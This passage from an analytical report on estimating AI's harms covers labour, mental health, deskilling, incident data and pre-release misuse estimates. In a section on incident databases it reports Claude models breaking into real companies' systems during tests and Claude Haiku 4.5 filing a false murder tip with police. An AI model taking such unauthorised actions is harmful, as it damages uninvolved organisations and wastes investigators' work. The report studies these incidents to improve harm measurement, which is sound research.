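In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reached a different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with those who did not, before and after the tools arrived. They found no effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

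The two findings can both be correct. The Danish study mostly follows people who already had jobs, while the American one also includes beginners whom firms never hired. The Danish data also end in 2024, when models could do much less than they can now. The American study is the better guide to entry-level work, but its 13 percent figure is a gap between groups. If the most exposed occupations would otherwise have employed a million young people, that gap does not mean 130,000 are out of work, because some will have found jobs elsewhere.

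An employer's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of its cause. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded about 55,000 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025, out of 1.2 million announced cuts. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the extra staff unnecessary, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff. The count also misses the jobs lost when a firm stops recruiting graduates, because the firm has no layoffs to announce.

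Theory and warnings do not fill this gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain why competing firms might automate too much, but they do not estimate how many jobs have been lost. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports on a letter in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warn that AI could displace workers on a large scale. The letter concerns the next ten years, so it should not count as evidence of past harm. Even a firm estimate of jobs lost would need further work before it could be included in a total, since lost wages are mostly a transfer rather than a net loss.

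### Mental health and dependence

Bharwani and colleagues cite a study in which adults who used AI daily were 30 percent more likely than non-users to have at least moderate depression. They also put the economic burden of mental illness in the United States at $282 billion a year. One can easily turn these figures into an impressive estimate. If a fifth of adults use AI daily, a relative risk of 1.3 gives an attributable fraction of 5.7 percent, or $16 billion of the yearly burden.

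That estimate would be worthless. The $282 billion covers every mental illness, not just depression, and the calculation ignores occasional users. Above all, depressed people may turn to chatbots because they are depressed. Bharwani and colleagues report that nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and many of them presumably had a problem before they asked. If existing depression explains the whole association, the correct figure is zero, and it could be negative if chatbots help some of these people.

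For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to become less dependent on the chatbot.

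In this trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it also cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. A trial like the one with Facebook could show this if it ran for several months and included heavy users of AI companions.

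An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few users, so trials also need to be large enough to report results separately for people who were isolated or ill at the start. The tobacco studies did not resolve the separate dispute over whether an account should include the losses of adult users.

### Lost skills

Some of the clearest evidence that people can lose a skill they already had comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterward, a relative fall of 21 percent.

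The study did not compare these clinics with any that never adopted the tool. The doctors also performed more colonoscopies in the later period, so haste or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. A staggered rollout across clinics would separate these explanations.

Students who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which some Turkish high school students had access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on an exam they took unaided. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice and about as well on the exam as students without AI. The loss therefore depended on how students used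 AI. The trial covered only a few class sessions, so it does not show whether the students later caught up.

*Cognitive Debt* offers a theory of what such losses would add up to. In the model, a person delegates a share a of their mental work to AI and spends effort x on deliberate practice. Their unaided skill k and their "cognitive debt" b, meaning work they produced with AI but could not check or reproduce themselves, change as follows:

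k next period = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

b next period = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

Skill fades at rate δ, and people rebuild it by practicing or by working unaided (the function ℓ). Debt grows at rate r and with each new piece of delegated work (the function d), and practice reduces it. The parameters ν and ρ measure how effective practice is.

The Polish and Turkish studies bear on the first equation, suggesting that people who do less unaided work have less skill, at least for a while. The alarming results depend more on the second equation, particularly on the assumption that r exceeds δ. The paper's simulation sets r at 10 percent and δ at 4 percent per period. At those rates, debt would double in about seven periods even if the person delegated nothing more, while skill would take 17 periods to halve without any unaided work or practice. The paper cites no measurement of r. If people can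 close a gap in their knowledge as easily after five years as after one, r may be close to zero.

The model also assumes that people have only one kind of skill, and it excludes AI that teaches. That is a large omission, as the Turkish students with the hint-giving version show. The paper cites two experiments as support. In one, professionals finished writing tasks 37 percent faster with AI. In the other, consultants who used AI did worse than colleagues without it on problems beyond the AI's abilities. The second result shows that people trusted AI too much while using it, not that they had lost a skill. Neither experiment retested people without AI months later.

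An employer could easily test one of the model's predictions, which is that highly skilled people gain most from AI, delegate more and therefore lose skill faster, until they may fall behind people who started with less. The paper acknowledges that the order reverses if AI helps less skilled people more. The employer could give all staff an unaided test every year and compare the results with records of their AI use. Ordinary output would not show the loss, because in the model the lost skill reduces output only when AI fails or faces a problem it cannot solve.

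### What incident databases can show

Incident databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm, mostly from journalists, researchers and AI companies. A well-documented case can establish that a type of harm occurs and how it came about. For example, if a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a user to stop taking medication and the user then stops, that is enough to show this can happen, even without a controlled trial.

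A database of incidents cannot show how often harm happens, because it records cases but not the number of people or conversations they came from. It also cannot show how many of those cases would have happened without the chatbot. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million people with that average risk use a chatbot, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect. A database that lists 20 such deaths is therefore compatible with the chatbot raising the risk, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. The number of entries may also rise simply because journalists have become more interested.

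Developers can supply the missing denominator from their logs, but they have to choose the right one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in all, or one in 120 million. The first rate is a better measure of the danger of running such tests with internet access, because the second depends mostly on how many unrelated transcripts the search included.

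Even a direct harm with a single recipient can go unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an officer.

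Attribution should have been easy in this case, because one model sent one false statement to one organization, which kept a copy. Yet anyone who had searched for incidents in September would have found nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the case in a group of incidents with "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair, since the tip went to spam. But if a detective had spent two days on it, the police would have recorded two days of work on a murder case, with nothing to indicate that AI had prompted the work. The break-ins took even longer to surface. One happened in January but wasn't found until August, because the first search had missed the transcripts that contained it.

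### Adding the estimates together

Adding up harms across categories can count the same loss more than once. In the FBI's data, each complaint has one crime type but can also carry labels such as "AI related" and "cryptocurrency". Losses in 2025 were $8.6 billion for investment fraud, $11.4 billion for complaints involving cryptocurrency and $0.9 billion for complaints that mention AI. These add up to $20.9 billion, slightly more than the total losses from all crimes in the report. Of the $893 million linked to AI, $632 million is also investment fraud and $659 million also involves cryptocurrency. The sum of those two amounts exceeds $893 million by about $398 million, so at least that much must fall into all three categories.

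The four AI harms overlap in similar ways. If a designer loses her job to AI, becomes depressed and pays for therapy, the bill could appear in both a jobs estimate and a mental health estimate. If a graduate earns less because he never learned to program, one analyst may count the lost earnings as eroded skill and another as a missing entry-level job. A deepfake of a celebrity promoting a fake investment is both fraud and unreliable information. To avoid double counting, an account should list final losses, such as money, time and illness, count each once, and use causes only to subdivide them.

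Attributable fractions can also add up to more than 100 percent, even when each is correct. Suppose a scam needs both an AI-cloned voice and a stolen list of phone numbers. Removing AI would prevent the whole loss, and so would preventing the data theft, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 percent. Both figures are useful for deciding what to prevent, but adding them counts the loss twice.

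A defensible dollar total for the harms AI has already caused can currently include only pollution. For each of the other harms, the table shows what an account could report and what would be needed to add that harm to the total.

| Harm | What an account can report now | In the dollar total? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant pollution | About $8 billion for 2025, if AI used a third of US data centers' electricity | Yes | A firmer figure for AI's share |
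| Fraud | $893 million of reported losses that mention AI | No | The share that depended on AI |
| Entry-level jobs | A 13 percent relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations | No | The number who found other work, and how long it took |
| Dependence on chatbots | Hours of use and documented cases of harm | No | A long trial that includes people who stop |
| Eroded skills | Scores on tests without AI | No | Whether the loss lasts, and what errors it causes |

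Fraud could probably be added to the total first, because its losses are already measured in dollars. A US account can count stolen money as a loss to the country, rather than a transfer within it, when the scammers are abroad, and the FBI traces most cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia. When the police seize scammers' computers, they could check which messages came from a model and compare how much the group stole before and after it began using one. A few dozen such cases would give a better estimate of AI's effect than thousands more complaints that only mention AI.

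## Why estimates made after the fact go wrong

An account of AI's past harms could still be unreliable even with better data on scams, jobs and skills. Researchers have had decades to study cigarettes, leaded gasoline and climate damage, yet some of their best-known estimates were far too low and others far too high, for reasons that also apply to AI.

### Harms left out for lack of evidence

Manning and colleagues left second-hand smoke out of their 1989 estimate because, as Viscusi explains, they thought the evidence was too fragmentary. Leaving a harm out of a total has the same effect as setting it to zero, so their estimate understated the cost of smoking to others.

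Viscusi added second-hand smoke five years later, with wide bounds. For lung cancer from exposure outside the home, EPA's figures implied about 1,700 deaths a year, while those of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, implied 171 to 880. EPA's estimate for heart disease from the same exposure was higher, at 8,760 to 17,520 deaths a year. Viscusi valued these deaths at $0.4 billion to $27.6 billion a year, depending on their number, the delay before they occur and the effect of lower tar.

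Adding this to the effects on insurance and pensions, before any adjustment for tar, gave a range from a net saving of 28 cents a pack to a net cost of 92 cents. The worst case was therefore well above the 53 cents a pack that smokers paid in tax. Viscusi concludes that the tax was enough even in the worst case, but his text gives the cost in that case as 43 cents. His summary table shows 92 cents, which is also the sum of his component figures.

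Later evidence suggests that the heart disease estimates, which Viscusi distrusted, were too low. The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed about 34,000 heart disease deaths a year to second-hand smoke, while the top of EPA's range was 24,000, including deaths from exposure at home. An account of AI that leaves chatbot dependence out of its dollar total should therefore state, next to that total, how large the omitted loss could plausibly be.

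### A product that keeps changing

If lung cancer appears 30 years after exposure and the study measuring it is ten years old, the estimate describes the cigarettes of 40 years ago. Average tar fell from 46.1 milligrams per cigarette in 1944 to 12 milligrams in 1994, so Viscusi reduced the estimated risks in proportion and also adjusted for the number of cigarettes each smoker consumed. The official estimate in 1985 was that 5 to 10 in 100 smokers would die of lung cancer. If those deaths reflected smoking 30 years earlier, his adjustment cut the range to 1.8 to 3.6 in 100.

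His figures did not account for the many smokers who inhaled low-tar cigarettes more deeply to get the same nicotine. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. In large American studies, men who smoked were about 12 times as likely to die of lung cancer in the 1960s as men who had never smoked, and about 25 times as likely in the 2000s. The tar adjustment therefore moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

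AI models change much faster than cigarettes did. Scaling a finding about an old model by a new model's score on a safety test would repeat the mistake made with tar. Suppose a new AI companion gives half as many harmful replies per thousand messages, but users like it more and send three times as many messages. Each user then receives 50 percent more harmful replies than before. If use stayed the same, the old finding could instead overstate the harm. Only new data on how people use the new model can show whether the old finding is too low or too high.

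### Harm that takes decades to discover

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, but according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, in the 1950s and 1960s they associated childhood lead poisoning mainly with old paint and with blood levels of at least 60 to 80 micrograms per deciliter. Some public health officials feared that a campaign against leaded gasoline would take resources away from the one against paint. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that much lower levels reduced IQ came in 1979, so for 56 years an account of the harms of driving would have left out this loss.

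*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. An individual would not notice a loss of that size. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

The estimate starts with blood tests of 11,616 young children in a national health survey between 1976 and 2016. No nationally representative tests exist for earlier years, so McFarland and colleagues worked out how children's blood lead had varied with sales of leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993. They then used sales figures to infer blood lead for 1940 to 1975. Finally, they sorted people into seven bands of childhood blood lead and calculated

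Total loss = Σ N × m × s

where N is the number of people in a band, m is the band's midpoint in micrograms per deciliter, and s is the IQ points lost per microgram. The value of s is highest at low levels of lead.

The inferred figures are right only if gasoline sales and blood lead had the same relationship before 1976 as afterward. Lead that had built up in city soil could have changed that relationship. McFarland and colleagues publish margins of error for the number of people in each band, but these do not cover uncertainty in s, which comes from a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies.

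Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, criticizes that analysis for choosing the blood test most strongly associated with IQ, which was the one taken closest to the IQ test. She argues that part of this association may reflect differences in parents' intelligence and home life. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, reply that the collaborators, who then included Ernhart, had agreed on this rule in advance. Agreeing in advance prevents researchers from picking a result they like, but a rule that selects the strongest association still favors large estimates. Confounding is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because animal studies show that lead damages the developing brain. If confounding explained half of the effect, the loss would still be 412 million IQ points.

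The total also includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, and it leaves out everyone who died before 2015, so it is not quite an estimate of the harm from gasoline.

McFarland and colleagues could make their estimate only because one federal agency had recorded gasoline sales since 1933 and another had tested children's blood. The phase-out of leaded gasoline also helped, because it let them compare years with very different exposure. Researchers studying AI cannot count on a similar decline in its use.

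### Lost comparison groups and company data

Depression among American teenagers began rising in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. By the time the possible link became a major public issue, nearly all teenagers used social media, which left few nonusers for comparison.

*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. But studies of this kind usually rely on people's own reports of how much they use their devices. Parry and colleagues (2021) compared such reports with device logs across many studies and found a correlation of only about 0.38. If the errors are random, they make a real harm look smaller, and a true correlation of 0.20 between use and depression would appear as about 0.08. Confounding can make the harm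 look larger if unhappy teenagers turn to their phones.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided both problems in *Social Media and Mental Health* by using Facebook's staggered rollout to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after the site reached their college. The study is strong evidence that the early Facebook caused harm, but it covers college students in the years before smartphones, and it was published 16 years after the rollout ended.

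Social media companies have much better data, including exact records of use, and they can run experiments. Court filings by American school districts, made public in November 2025, describe a 2020 study by Meta in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers. Outside researchers cannot judge how much without the data.

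Lawsuits can force companies to release such documents, but usually years later, and each side selects the ones that help its case. A verdict that a product harmed one teenager is weak evidence of what share of teenage depression the product causes. AI developers hold the same kinds of records, so the evidence on chatbots could end up equally one-sided.

### Mistakes in a published estimate

*The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to measure how weather affects economic growth. It concluded that climate change would reduce world income by 19 percent by 2050 even if countries immediately made drastic cuts to emissions. *Nature* published the paper in April 2024 and retracted it in December 2025.

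Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) reports that the retracted paper put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049 and that other publications had cited it 168 times. *Nature*'s July 2024 correction covered only rows of data printed as decimals instead of percentage points. Two commentaries criticized the paper in August 2025. One, by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, found that faulty data from Uzbekistan alone had raised the projected loss for 2100 from 23 percent of world output to 62 percent. The other argued that the paper understated its uncertainty by treating neighboring regions as independent.

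Kotz and colleagues agreed to the retraction and told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. Their revised analysis widened the likely range of losses by mid-century from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The mistakes greatly exaggerated the damage for 2100, but for 2050 they mainly made the estimate look more precise than it was.

By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had already used the paper's results in a recent update of its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke (2025) complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to act after learning of serious flaws in the paper.

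The delay is a fair criticism, but critics could at least check the work, since the files needed to reproduce it are public. *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) is the August 2025 update of those files. An error like the one in the Uzbekistan data could go unnoticed indefinitely in a study based on a company's private chatbot logs.

### Overestimated costs of regulation

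Estimates of the cost of preventing harm also go wrong. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' predictions for 28 rules with later assessments of what the rules cost. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

One reason is that people find cheaper ways to comply. The working version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of a proposed limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle. The estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but they changed their practices and destroyed three.

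A low final cost can also mean that a rule achieved less than planned. A 1976 rule to protect workers at coke ovens, which supply fuel for steelmaking, cost far less than predicted, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. In such cases the prediction overstated the benefits as well as the cost.

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) shows that frequent overestimates do not prove bias. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $300 million. The expected cost is $100 million, and a regulator who predicts that amount will be right on average across many such rules. Yet the prediction will be too high four times out of five, and the average ratio of predicted to actual cost will be 1.67.

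Simpson found only 18 pairs of estimates that he could compare numerically, and they gave no clear evidence of bias. A moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample that small. He also cites a 2005 review by the White House budget office, in which 16 of 40 predictions were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 newer comparisons, which suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 10 of the 22 benefit predictions were too high by at least 25 percent, six were fairly accurate and six were too low. These errors are large enough that a developer's forecast of a safeguard's cost deserves as much scrutiny as a critic's forecast of harm.

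### False alarms

A government can also act against a danger that turns out not to exist. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on products containing the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms and confirmed only four, including saccharin. The European Environment Agency later published Hansen and Tickner's account of this work, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Dialogue Earth reports that about a third of the 88 were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still inconclusive.

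Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counted some highly uncertain risks as real even though nobody had shown any harm. If all of the roughly 29 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, they alone would raise the number of false alarms from four to about 33, more than a third of the list. The study shows that critics often call a warning false without good evidence, but not that false alarms are rare.

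### Bias or a selection of famous cases

Tobacco and lead are famous because their harms turned out to be large, so they cannot show how often early estimates are too low. Few people write histories of products that researchers investigated and found harmless. The European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings consist mostly of warnings that governments ignored. For its first report, the agency also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

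Reviews of regulation have a similar problem, because they can cover only rules whose costs someone went back to study. In the 1999 version of Harrington and colleagues' study, eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of these eight. Across all 25 rules, predictions of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high for 12 and too low for six. Without the eight market-based rules, they were too high for about five and too low for six, so the apparent tendency to overestimate disappears.

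The record therefore supports the conclusion that early totals will be too low if a harm is real but develops slowly, because the harm counts as zero until someone discovers it. It does not justify multiplying estimates of AI's harms by a standard correction.

A fair test of bias would begin with a list of products drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. For AI, researchers could start now by listing every suspected harm, its predicted size and a date for checking it. They would then have to report on every harm on the list, including those that never appeared.

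### What to record from the start

Lutter, in *Regulatory policy*, identifies missing data, especially the lack of suitable control groups, as a major obstacle to learning what EPA's rules have achieved. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add that federal agencies rarely compare actual costs and benefits when they reassess their rules. The table lists what researchers would need in order to do better with AI.

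| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Skills and well-being of the same people over time, starting before they use AI | Researchers have to guess the starting point, as with blood lead before 1976 |
| Each person's hours and type of use, from developers' logs | Errors in people's own reports hide real effects |
| The model version behind each use, with working copies of retired models | Nobody can tell whether an old finding applies to a new model |
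| Release dates by region, with some regions chosen at random to wait | No comparison group remains once everyone has access |
| The same outcomes for people who do not use AI | Harm to bystanders goes uncounted |
| Predictions of harms and of safeguard costs, made in advance | Later reviews cover only the famous cases |
| Original data and code, open to outside researchers | Mistakes stay hidden |

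Sharing developers' logs would require strict privacy protection, because conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than medical records. Independent researchers could work with the logs on secure computers and publish only aggregate results.

Measurements taken before people start using AI are the most urgent. A developer can keep its logs and release them in ten years, but if a child started using a chatbot this year without being tested first, nobody can go back and test her.

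## Estimating harm before a model is released

None of those records exist for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The developer has only test results, such as the share of hacking exercises the model can complete, and must use them to estimate the harm a release would do. Economists call this an ex ante estimate, and one made after deployment an ex post estimate.

### From a test result to expected harm

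For deliberate misuse, analysts multiply four factors:

Extra harm = actors × attempts per actor × rise in the chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals would use a new model to break into companies, and each makes 5 attempts a year. The model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds from 6 to 8 percent, and a successful break-in costs the victim $2 million. The 5,000 attempts a year then produce 100 more successful break-ins, which cost the victims $200 million.

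| Factor | Example | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | Police and security firms' reports | Depends on who can get access |
| Attempts | 5 a year | Records of past attacks | Failed attempts often go unrecorded |
| Rise in success | 2 percentage points | Trials and expert estimates | Volunteers differ from criminals |
| Loss | $2 million | Insurance claims and surveys | A few huge losses dominate the average |

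The test result is evidence mainly about the third factor, so two models with the same score can do very different amounts of harm if only vetted security firms can use one and anyone can download the other.

The short formula also assumes that the model changes nothing except the chance of success. A more general version is

Extra harm = N₁P₁L₁ − N₀P₀L₀

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that each succeeds and L the loss per success, with the release (1) and without it (0). If the model also saves criminals enough time for a sixth attempt each year, successes rise from 300 to 480 and the extra harm is $360 million.

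Now suppose that each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of

exp(√4 × ln 3) = 3² = 9

or $22 million to $1.8 billion. If all four errors went the same way, the factor would be 3⁴ = 81, and the range would be $2.5 million to $16 billion. Independence is doubtful here, because a model that makes break-ins easier may also attract more criminals and let them attack richer companies.

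Multiplying four best guesses can also understate the expected harm, because high outcomes raise the average by more than low ones reduce it. If each guess is as likely to be too low as too high, and the threefold ranges are 90 percent intervals with a bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale, the expected harm is about $490 million.

### Measuring uplift in a trial

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. Researchers can measure it in a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use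 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95 percent range of 0.69 to 2.35.

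Applied to the 6.6 percent success rate without AI, the estimated effect is a rise of 2.1 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 8.9. If a hacking trial gave the same result, the change in harm in the example could be anything from a reduction of about $200 million to an increase of about $890 million, even if the other three factors were known exactly. A larger trial would narrow the range, but researchers would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 8.6 percent.

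The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence about what trained biologists could do, or about newer models, which may not make the mistakes that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight computer-based biology benchmarks, a design that is easier to repeat for each new model. Such tests do not involve handling cells and equipment, so they could overstate what novices would achieve in a laboratory.

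### Asking experts and forecasters

When a trial is impractical, analysts can ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately, discuss one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran one for the nonprofit SaferAI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

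Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated factors such as the number of criminal groups and the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Ideally, experts whose estimates were far from the group average would have given wide ranges, but only some did. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that baseline.

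Forecasters may know less about the subject than subject experts, but others can check their past predictions. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The difference implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

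Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The mistake suggests that many of the experts had not kept up with the technology whose effects they were judging, though it does not show that the 1.5 percent figure is wrong.

### Analogies and pilots

Earlier technologies can give a first estimate of how criminals will respond to a new model. Some ransomware developers supply ready-made software to partners who carry out the attacks. The growth in attacks after this began is a rough guide to what happens when a tool lowers the skill required. The comparison is imperfect because those partners have to deal with other criminals and share the proceeds, while almost anyone can use a chatbot cheaply.

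In a limited pilot, a developer gives the model to a small group and monitors how they use it. This produces data on real use, but the participants are usually vetted, and criminals are unlikely to volunteer. A pilot also cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants causes serious damage, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. That would mean 100,000 cases among 100 million users.

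### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cybercrime, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each begins with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. In the ransomware model, nine steps can fail, from getting into the network (60 percent chance of success) to locking the files (80 percent). The attack works only if every step does, so they multiply the chances of success at each step, given success in the step before. Using their most likely values, the attack has about a 6.4 percent chance of success.

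They had little data on how often a criminal group tries and fails. They derived about 150 attempts a year from how much work a group can do, 350 from the number of known successes and 400 from how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The estimate of 350 attempts assumes that 10 percent succeed. If only 5 percent did, the same number of known successes would imply 700 attempts, so the errors in the success rate and the number of attempts would cancel out when the two are multiplied. An estimate tied to an observed total in this way can be more reliable than the numbers used to calculate it.

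The experts then estimated each factor again for attackers whose AI can solve particular benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues took these tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to estimate a range of yearly damage.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On ransomware, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and their estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate.

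In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage. In the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the high values that raise an average. To that extent, the fall is an artifact of the method and not evidence that AI hinders these attacks.

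Validation has so far consisted of expert review. One expert checked each baseline, and one looked for implausible values among the simulated estimates. Murray and colleagues have not tested the totals against later losses, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply similar methods to the release of a model. They assume that cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year without AI, and they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. Their main evidence of the model's ability is a test in which it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. They gave no figure for biological misuse because they considered the evidence too limited.

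Their $67.9 billion estimate uses a world without AI as the baseline, so it is not the marginal harm of one release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. An estimate for a public release of Mythos Preview should leave out the damage attackers could already do with GPT-5.5.

The figure also does not account for defenders' use of AI. About 73 percent of it comes from phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most advanced. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of that damage, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

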